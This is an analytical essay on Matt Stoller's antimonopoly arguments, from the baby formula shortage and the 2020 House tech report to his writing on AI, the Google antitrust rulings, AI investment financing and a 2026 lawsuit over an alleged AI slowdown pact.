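Stoller's work on baby formula, in *BIG* and elsewhere, shows how he moves from evidence to a policy demand. In February 2022 Abbott, the largest American formula manufacturer, closed a plant in Michigan over bacterial contamination, and shops across the country ran short. That June Stoller wrote in The Guardian that better policy would have prevented the shortage. He explained why in an interview for America's Why Project's *How Monopoly Capitalism Challenges American Democracy*.

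Stoller started with the biggest buyer of formula, the federal government, which buys it through WIC, a nutrition program for low-income mothers and young children. Each state gives essentially all of its WIC business to one manufacturer. In his account, these contracts left the country with only three producers, so the others could not fill the gap when one failed. He calls the government a "power buyer", a customer large enough to shape an industry. He proposes that it buy from several suppliers, so that any one of them can fail without causing a shortage.

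The count of three leaves out Perrigo, which made most store-brand formula, but three companies did hold all the WIC contracts. Cost is a harder problem for Stoller's remedy. States use a single supplier because manufacturers offer large rebates to win the whole contract. If a can costs $20 wholesale and the winner gives back $18, the state pays $2 a can and can use the savings to help more families. A company promised only a third of the business would have less reason to offer such a large rebate. Stoller's remedy would therefore make the supply more secure but raise WIC's costs, and he does not estimate by how much. In 2022 Congress allowed WIC to relax its rules in emergencies but kept the single-supplier contracts.

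### The 2020 House report

In October 2020 the House antitrust subcommittee, chaired by the Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, published a report of more than 400 pages on Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon. The sixteen-month investigation had involved seven hearings and about 1.3 million documents, and Khan was a leading member of the subcommittee's staff. The next day, in *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*, Stoller called the report the most important congressional document on corporate power in decades.

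The subcommittee found that each company controlled a gateway that other businesses needed, such as Apple's App Store or Amazon's marketplace. The owner of a gateway can watch its customers' sales, copy the products that do well and charge whatever it likes for access. Many of the businesses that relied on these gateways were afraid to testify. The four companies had bought more than 500 others since 1998. The FTC knew in advance about most of the acquisitions the report discussed, but tried to block none of them. Meanwhile, federal enforcers had pursued "ice skating teachers and organists". Stoller enjoyed Amazon's answer when it was asked for its ten main competitors. It named 1,700 companies, including a beef jerky seller and a firm Amazon owned.

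He sorted the recommendations into four groups:

- Congress should break up the platforms by law and make them offer rivals equal access.
- It should tighten the rules on monopolies and mergers and overturn several Supreme Court precedents, including those on pricing below cost.
- It should give the enforcement agencies more money and watch them more closely.
- It should make it easier for private citizens to sue monopolists.

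Stoller compared the first proposal to a 1906 law that kept railroads from owning coal mines. A railroad that also mined coal could charge rival mines more for transport, and Amazon has a similar opportunity when it sells its own goods alongside those of merchants who depend on its website. The second proposal would require a dominant platform to prove that buying another company was harmless, whereas at present the government generally has to prove harm.

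Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, agreed with much of the diagnosis but wanted milder remedies. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, dissented. Stoller wrote that lawyers for Google, Amazon and Facebook had "probably" financed and written Jordan's dissent, but gave no evidence for this claim.

He also predicted that "over the next four years, large technology platforms will be broken up". A year earlier he had correctly forecast both the report and a federal antitrust suit against Google, which came two weeks after this post. But the main break-up bill cleared the House Judiciary Committee by only one vote in June 2021 and never reached the floor, and after four years none of the four companies had been broken up. The investment analysts whom Stoller quoted in support had warned that a break-up law would be a "tougher sell" even if Democrats controlled Washington.

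The mistake came from his theory of change. Stoller argued that earlier governments had tolerated monopolies because most people, including left-wing protesters who mourned Steve Jobs in 2011, saw nothing wrong with them. He believed that people had since changed their minds, as they had about gay marriage, and that policy would follow. By late 2025, in the America's Why Project interview, he was explaining why policy had not followed. He said most people want a strong privacy law, but the technology companies can stop one because they fund campaigns and think tanks and own the channels through which politicians reach voters. This explanation fits the fate of the break-up bill better than his earlier one. It also implies that his program will be harder to carry out, since the companies he wants Congress to restrain can block the legislation.

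Stoller's own influence on the report is difficult to measure. Cicilline called his work "an inspiration", according to AELP's biography of him. In a 2020 email to supporters, *Confronting America's Concentration Crisis*, AELP said it had joined more than 20 other organizations in making the case for break-ups to Congress. Both are signs of access and shared ideas, but neither ties a particular finding or recommendation to Stoller. Khan, who had made her own case against Amazon three years earlier, is a more obvious source for much of the report.

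### Working with Republicans

Stoller looks for openings like Buck's partial agreement. In May 2020 he had defended Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, on Twitter. He noted Hawley's proposals to support workers' pay and restrain monopolies, and complained that people on the left called Hawley a fraud or a fascist as an "in-group social signal". *The progressive firebrand winning over Republicans* (2023), Politico Magazine's introduction to a profile by Nancy Scola, describes Hawley as the first state attorney general to sue Google on antitrust grounds.

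Stoller praises Republicans when they agree with AELP and criticizes Democrats when they do not. Scola described the aim as getting the two parties to compete to be tougher on monopoly. Stoller told Roll Call in 2024, "I talk more to the right because that's where the problem is." The interview paired him with Oren Cass, a former adviser to Mitt Romney who founded American Compass to move Republicans away from free-market economics. Stoller sits on American Compass's advisory board. Both men think economists leave out what they cannot measure, such as the pride people take in their work, and both blame a consensus that the two parties shared from the 1970s on. But Cass wants to build a Republican majority of working-class voters, while AELP is officially nonpartisan and stays out of elections.

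Roll Call checked their optimism against the bills they could cite. Senators from both parties, including Hawley and JD Vance, had backed stricter rail safety rules after a 2023 derailment in Ohio, but the bill had stalled. The two antitrust measures of 2022 are better evidence for the strategy because they became law with some Republican votes, though they changed procedure and did not break up any companies. Hawley has kept working with Democrats, and AELP's *Morgan's Monopoly Digest* (2025) promotes a bill on airport gates that he wrote with Elizabeth Warren.

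Politico's profile also describes Stoller as believing that breaking up monopolies is so urgent that nearly any other cause or political relationship should give way to it. Critics in the profile call this tunnel vision and expect it to end in political ruin. Tim Wu, who had advised Biden on competition policy, said that Stoller had a "direct line to the White House", so his choice of friends mattered.

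"Republicans believe different things than we do," Stoller answered. "That's just the reality." He said the choice was to work with them where views overlap or to refuse and leave cancer patients without affordable drugs. This is a good defense of voting with Hawley on drug prices but a weaker defense of praising him, because public praise from a progressive can help a politician win on every other issue too. By 2025, Stoller himself was using Donald Trump's second inauguration, with technology billionaires inside the Capitol and ordinary supporters out in the cold, to illustrate monopoly joined to the state.

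In 2026 Stoller defended Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine accused of threatening a former girlfriend, as "a rejection of Dem HR lady politics". After Platner was later accused of rape, Stoller wrote that Gaza and oligarchy were great moral sins but Platner's "messy personal life" was not. Critics, including Monica Potts in The New Republic, responded that progressives had excused Platner too often.

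### Housing and the "abundance" dispute

Stoller has been less patient with liberals who disagree with him. *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, argued that Democrats' own rules, such as zoning and slow permitting, had made homes and infrastructure scarce. Stoller replied with a post titled "An Abundance of Sleaze: How a Beltway Brain Trust Sells Oligarchy to Liberals".

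The factual part of the dispute was about house builders. In 2025 *BIG* published an essay by Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer, who blamed rising prices in Texas cities largely on big national builders and their financiers. He argued that small builders lost their bank loans after the 2008 crash, while large companies could still raise money on Wall Street, buy land and build slowly enough to protect their prices. Thompson checked the sources for the claims about Dallas and concluded that the sources did not support those claims. Dallas had many competing builders, and the research Musharbash relied on had found the harm in much more concentrated markets.

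An antimonopolist can answer that a count for the whole region doesn't show who owns the land. A family looking in one suburb gains little from twenty builders elsewhere if two companies hold all the nearby lots. Strict zoning would make this worse, because scarce lots are easier to buy up, so both explanations can be true. Settling the question would require data on who owns the lots in each suburb and how quickly the owners build. Without that data, Thompson has the stronger case on Dallas, which is an odd example of builders holding back because it has long been among the country's busiest places for new housing.

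Noah Smith, an economics writer who had supported tougher antitrust enforcement for years, broke with the movement partly over its treatment of Klein and Thompson. In his Noahpinion post *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he argued that the movement's leaders treat monopoly as the cause of nearly every problem and their critics as paid agents. He pointed out that corporate landlords, whom the movement also often criticizes, own a tiny share of American homes, and that some evidence shows they charge lower rents.

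Smith also cited research that found companies' markups, the gap between prices and costs, roughly unchanged during the inflation that followed the pandemic. AELP, however, had called corporate power a key contributor to that inflation, and in May 2024 *BIG* ran the headline "An Oil Price-Fixing Conspiracy Caused 27% of All Inflation Increases in 2021". Steady average markups across the economy do not rule out collusion in one industry. But the headline relied on the FTC's allegations about one oil executive, which were made during a merger review, were never tested in court, and cannot support such an exact figure.

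Smith's argument about profits is less convincing. He holds that companies with low margins, such as grocers, cannot be controlling their markets. Stoller usually replies to economists that they overlook risks they cannot price, and his example is rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and missiles. Chinese producers took over the industry, which is worth only about a billion dollars, and cut prices whenever Americans tried to return. The low prices looked like a bargain until China threatened to stop the supply. Producers can therefore have power even when profits are small, but the example applies to goods that buyers cannot easily replace and does little to support the case against supermarkets.

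To support the accusation of bad faith, Stoller can point to the break with New America and to the House report, which described how the platforms fund think tanks and academics. Looking at who funds people is a reasonable way to decide whose claims to check first. But it can't show that Klein and Thompson are wrong about zoning, just as Omidyar's grants don't show that AELP is wrong about Amazon.

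## Writing about AI, 2023 to 2026

Stoller came to write about AI through a lawsuit he was already following. The Justice Department had sued Google in 2020 for monopolizing internet search, and the trial opened on 12 September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shortly before it began, Stoller and Sharda argued in *The Google Search Trial*, an essay for AELP, that the outcome would help decide who controlled AI.

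### The Google search trial

The case centered on contracts under which Google paid Apple, Samsung, wireless carriers and browser makers to make its search engine the default. According to the government's complaint, these contracts covered just under 60 percent of American searches, and nearly half of the rest came through Google's own products, such as the Chrome browser, so Google controlled the channels for about 80 percent of searches. A new search engine needs many queries to learn which results people find useful. Stoller and his co-author, Sahaj Sharda, cited research suggesting that extra queries help less and less after a certain point. A rival therefore doesn't need to be as big as Google, but it does need enough users to reach that point, and Stoller and Sharda argued that the contracts prevented this.

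Their main example was Neeva, an ad-free subscription search engine founded by a former head of Google's ad business. Neeva had built its own AI model, and people who tried it liked it, but few switched from their default search engine, and it closed in the spring of 2023. Stoller and Sharda thought it would probably have survived if Google's contracts had been banned, though Neeva also charged for search, which Google offered for free. Bing fits their argument less well. It was already the default in Microsoft's own browser, and Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to it in February 2023, but its market share was still 3 percent that summer, so being the default is evidently not enough to keep users.

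Stoller and Sharda also claimed in the essay that Google had the technology for generative AI but held it back, and that the much smaller OpenAI released it. Stoller repeated the claim that December. They explained Google's decision with a theory of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a search monopolist earns $100 from the ads beside its results, and a chatbot that gives one direct answer would replace those ads and earn $60. The monopolist would lose $40 by launching the chatbot, while a newcomer with no ads would gain $60.

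The record supports the claim that Google delayed releasing a chatbot. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and Google demonstrated a chatbot in 2021, but it offered none to the general public until after OpenAI had. Google's motive is less certain, because in December 2022 its leaders told employees that a chatbot's mistakes could damage the company's reputation, a risk that Arrow's theory leaves out. Stoller and Sharda also compared Google to AT&T, which invented an answering machine and kept it off the market, but Google published its design and OpenAI built on it.

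Google's later conduct does not fit the claim well. It released its own chatbot in March 2023 and put AI answers at the top of its search results the following year, and its Gemini models now compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2025, Marcus wrote in *A tale of two AI capitalisms* that Google would readily step in if OpenAI failed. The claim therefore describes Google only until 2022, and the later evidence supports a narrower claim that Google acted once a competitor forced it to. The essay partly anticipated this, warning that Google could use its search monopoly to promote its own AI.

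### Access to capital

A few months earlier, in The Washington Post's *AI's steep costs are already triggering competition concerns* (June 2023), Stoller had called the expense of running AI models one of the industry's "choke points". A choke point is an input or channel, such as capital, chips or cloud computing, whose owner can keep rivals out of a market. Early chatbots could lose money each time someone used them. A company with large profits from search or software could absorb those losses for years, but a start-up had to keep finding investors. Stoller said that only some firms could pay if entry cost a billion dollars, and he expected "more consolidation" without enforcement.

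The International Center for Law & Economics disputes this view in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, which argues that after several years of investment and official inquiries, nobody has demonstrated lasting market power or harm to competition. The argument is good for the models themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google at the top, and Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and that are a few months behind the best.

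Stoller's prediction of consolidation has so far failed for AI models, but his account of who can pay for them has held up fairly well. Anthropic raised much of its money from Amazon and Google, which also rent it computing power. Even a market with several strong competitors can depend on a few suppliers, which can then raise prices or favor a partner.

### AI as a business method

Stoller set out his general position on AI in *5 questions for Matt Stoller*, an email interview for Politico's technology newsletter (Robertson, 2023). He said that AI "probably isn't overhyped, but the policy discourse is". He called AI "a business method, not a product" and compared it to the wheel, which is used in trains, cars, toys and factory machines but has no regulator of its own in any country. Lawmakers instead write rules for each industry and apply general legal ideas such as fraud.

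On 15 December 2023, a week after European negotiators agreed on a law covering AI in general, Stoller said that "AI policy" was a substitute for the "grubby work" of learning how each market operates. He would instead study AI in search through the Google cases, AI in health care through UnitedHealth's use of its data, and the building of language models through Nvidia's market power and competition in cloud computing.

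The approach works well when the harm is specific to one industry. If an insurer uses software to reject valid claims, an insurance regulator can punish the rejections without deciding whether the software counts as AI. The rule also continues to apply when the technology changes.

It works less well when a model carries the same risk in every use. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses in computer networks well enough for an amateur to attack a hospital. A health regulator can tell the hospital to improve its defenses, and prosecutors can charge the attacker, but neither can make the developer test the model before releasing it. A flaw in a general model can also spread to every product built on it, unlike a crack in one truck's wheel.

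Since then, American policy has moved toward rules for the models themselves. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system to evaluate the most advanced models and give the government early access to them. Two members of Congress had just released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Later that month, Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the government was already licensing such models without admitting it. The claim that "there isn't 'AI policy'" no longer describes Washington, though Stoller can still argue that this is the wrong way to make rules.

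Supporters of federal pre-emption want Congress to override state AI laws, and the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1. In Boondoggle's *The Bipartisan State Hatred of Trump's AI Preemption Push*, Pat Garofalo welcomed the states' resistance. Garofalo has led AELP's work on state and local policy, but the article gives his position, not Stoller's. Pre-emption poses a problem for anyone who thinks of AI as a method used everywhere, because Congress would have to decide which state laws are about AI. For example, a rule on how insurers use software to judge claims could count as insurance law or AI law.

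### The $100 billion cap

In the same interview, Stoller proposed capping the market value of any corporation at $100 billion. He argued that engineers at the largest technology companies spend most of their time in meetings or waiting for permission, and that smaller companies would put these engineers' knowledge to use. As a simpler first step, he suggested separating YouTube from the rest of Google.

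Google's parent company was worth about $1.7 trillion at the time, so the cap would have split it into at least 17 companies. The cap would also have applied to dozens of businesses that nobody has shown to be monopolies, because market value measures what investors expect a company to earn, regardless of its market share. A rise in share prices could push a company above the cap without any change in its conduct. Stoller did not explain how the government would handle such cases.

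OpenAI is a difficult case for the cap. When Stoller praised it as "a much smaller firm", it was arranging a share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. In October 2024 new investors valued it at $157 billion. If the cap applied to private companies, it would have forced OpenAI, Stoller's example of a nimble competitor, to split up less than a year after the interview. OpenAI had also relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft, a company far above the limit. Stoller's June remark about capital explains why it needed such a backer. If advanced models cost billions to build, a policy of keeping companies small also needs a new way to fund the models, such as shared or public computing centers. Stoller does not propose one in the interview.

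### The rulings on Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Stoller discussed the ruling with Zitron in *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies* and made his argument in political terms, calling a monopoly a "private government" over a market. He cited a plumber who feared Google more than the state because the state could fine him, but Google could put him out of business by removing him from its maps.

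In April 2025, a second court found that Google had also monopolized parts of the technology for selling advertising on websites. Publishers used Google's software to manage their ad space, and Google's exchange, AdX, to auction it. The Justice Department asked both courts to order a break-up, but neither did.

| Case | What the government wanted Google to sell | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|---|
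| Search | The Chrome browser, and possibly the Android phone system | September 2025: no sale. Google may not sign exclusive contracts and must share some data with rivals, but it may keep paying for default placement. |
| Advertising technology | AdX, and if necessary more of its publisher software | September 2026: no sale. Google must follow rules of conduct under a monitor. |

Mehta had found that payments for default placement were at the center of Google's illegal conduct. He still declined to ban them because, according to Eugene Kimmelman of Harvard's Kennedy School, he feared that a ban would hurt partners such as Apple, disrupt consumers and leave Google with a windfall. Apple alone received roughly $20 billion a year, which Google would have kept. AI was another reason for his restraint. Jacobin's *Google's Monopoly Sentence* (2025) complained that Mehta had left "market forces",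 meaning Google's new AI competitors, to discipline the company.

The market for AI influenced the outcome of the case, whereas Stoller and Sharda had expected the reverse. They still got part of what they wanted, because the order also bars Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini app. A start-up with a better chatbot can now make a deal with a phone maker that already has a contract with Google, but Google can still outbid the start-up for the best position.

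Ingram set out to answer critics of the decision, including Stoller, in *The Google decision isn't popular but it's the right one*. Nidhi Hegde, executive director of Stoller's employer, AELP, called the decision "pure judicial cowardice" in a statement that The Verge quoted. The Justice Department is appealing, according to Thurrott's *U.S. Will Not Break Up Google's Ad Business*.

The advertising case divided people along similar lines. In its brief, the Department of Justice argued that only a sale would work, because rules of conduct would require Google to act against its own interests and would turn judges into "ad tech bureaucrats". *Court's Rejection of Google Ad Tech Breakup Is a Win*, from ITIF, the think tank that Robert Atkinson founded, argued that a break-up was inappropriate because the judge had found Google's purchases of the relevant companies lawful. That is a difficulty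 for the government, though a company can buy a business legally and then use it illegally.

Barry Lynn, Stoller's former director at Open Markets, also accused both judges of cowardice. He told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that winning the cases was still a huge victory because people had laughed at the idea of bringing them ten years earlier. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer now at Princeton, instead blamed the government for lacking the engineers to disprove Google's claim that separating its systems would be nearly impossible. Google made that claim while advertising how well its AI could rewrite software. Kshirsagar's criticism is more useful to Stoller's movement, because enforcers can hire engineers before the next case.

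### The AI bubble

By October 2025 Stoller was writing mostly about the money behind AI. China had just announced export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and many other electronic products. In that week's *Monopoly Round-Up* in *BIG*, he warned that China could now decide whether Americans went on building AI data centers. He still described AI as a "genuine technological innovation" but called the investment in it a bubble that was holding up the American economy. In his account, a few people at a few very profitable companies had bet the country's money on data centers.

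He used Meta to show how such decisions escape discipline. The company had spent $45 billion on virtual reality with little to show for it, yet Mark Zuckerberg's fortune had doubled and, Stoller wrote, investors "had no problem with this". But Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors objected to that spending, and Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs. He holds a majority of the votes, however, so shareholders could sell their shares but not stop him, and advertising profits kept paying for the project. The example supports Stoller's point about control better than his point about investors.

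Soon afterward, at the end of October, Trump met Xi Jinping and China suspended the new controls for a year. This eased the danger from China, but the dependence on Chinese producers remained.

In 2023 Stoller said that big companies hold back technology that threatens their business, but in the round-up two years later he accused them of spending too much on it. Both complaints are about decisions by a small group with monopoly profits, but Arrow's theory explains only the first. A company afraid of losing its position may well overspend to keep it, which is closer to how Google and Meta have behaved since ChatGPT's release.

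Stoller and his co-host David Dayen discussed AI financing in the Organized Money episode *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*. Their guests were Advait Arun, who had written a paper on data center finance, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They talked about how the bubble might burst and about the return of credit default swaps, which Stoller knew from the 2008 crisis and which pay out when a borrower fails to repay.

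A related practice is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, while OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that a gigawatt of data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. For every gigawatt, Nvidia would pay $10 billion for OpenAI shares and receive about $35 billion in sales. OpenAI and its partners would have to provide the other $40 billion to $50 billion.

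On these figures, up to two-sevenths of Nvidia's sales under the plan would have been paid for with its own money. Investors who took those sales as independent demand would overestimate that demand. If OpenAI did badly, Nvidia would lose both a customer and the value of its OpenAI shares. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, and the arrangement pays off if the customer's revenue grows fast enough. But a smaller chip maker cannot offer $100 billion with its products, so such deals can also make capital a barrier to competition. The plan was only a letter of intent, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

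The podcast's tone became more skeptical in 2026. In June, Dayen and Stoller (2026) interviewed the writer Cory Doctorow on *Organized Money*. Doctorow wants AI to serve workers as a tool and objects to employers using it to discipline them. In their summary, the hosts said that AI "might just be useful once we get through the huckster phase" and called a bust inevitable. Dayen and Stoller's August 2026 episode with Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the industry, described AI as "part vaporware, part useful tool" and still "stuck in the mud". That judgment was outdated within a month, when AI had solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The financial argument may still hold, because a technology can work and still earn less than its builders borrowed, as many railroad investors learned in the nineteenth century.

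### The proposed antitrust waiver

A dispute over AI safety became an antitrust case in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relied on public statements by the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company would not wait for one.

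Competitors who agree to hold back better products normally break the law, because customers get less for their money. Supporters of a waiver argue that a company that slows down alone loses business to the others, so none will be careful unless all are. Opponents suspect the companies of protecting their lead. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but proposed a structure for safety talks. Daniel Hanley has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, so the article gives some indication of opinion in the antimonopoly movement, though not of Stoller's own views.

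The lawsuit applies the Sherman Act, a general law from 1890, to AI companies, much as the wheel analogy recommends. That law can punish a cartel, but telling a cartel from a sensible precaution requires judging how dangerous the next models are, and a court that knows only the market for chatbot subscriptions cannot judge that.
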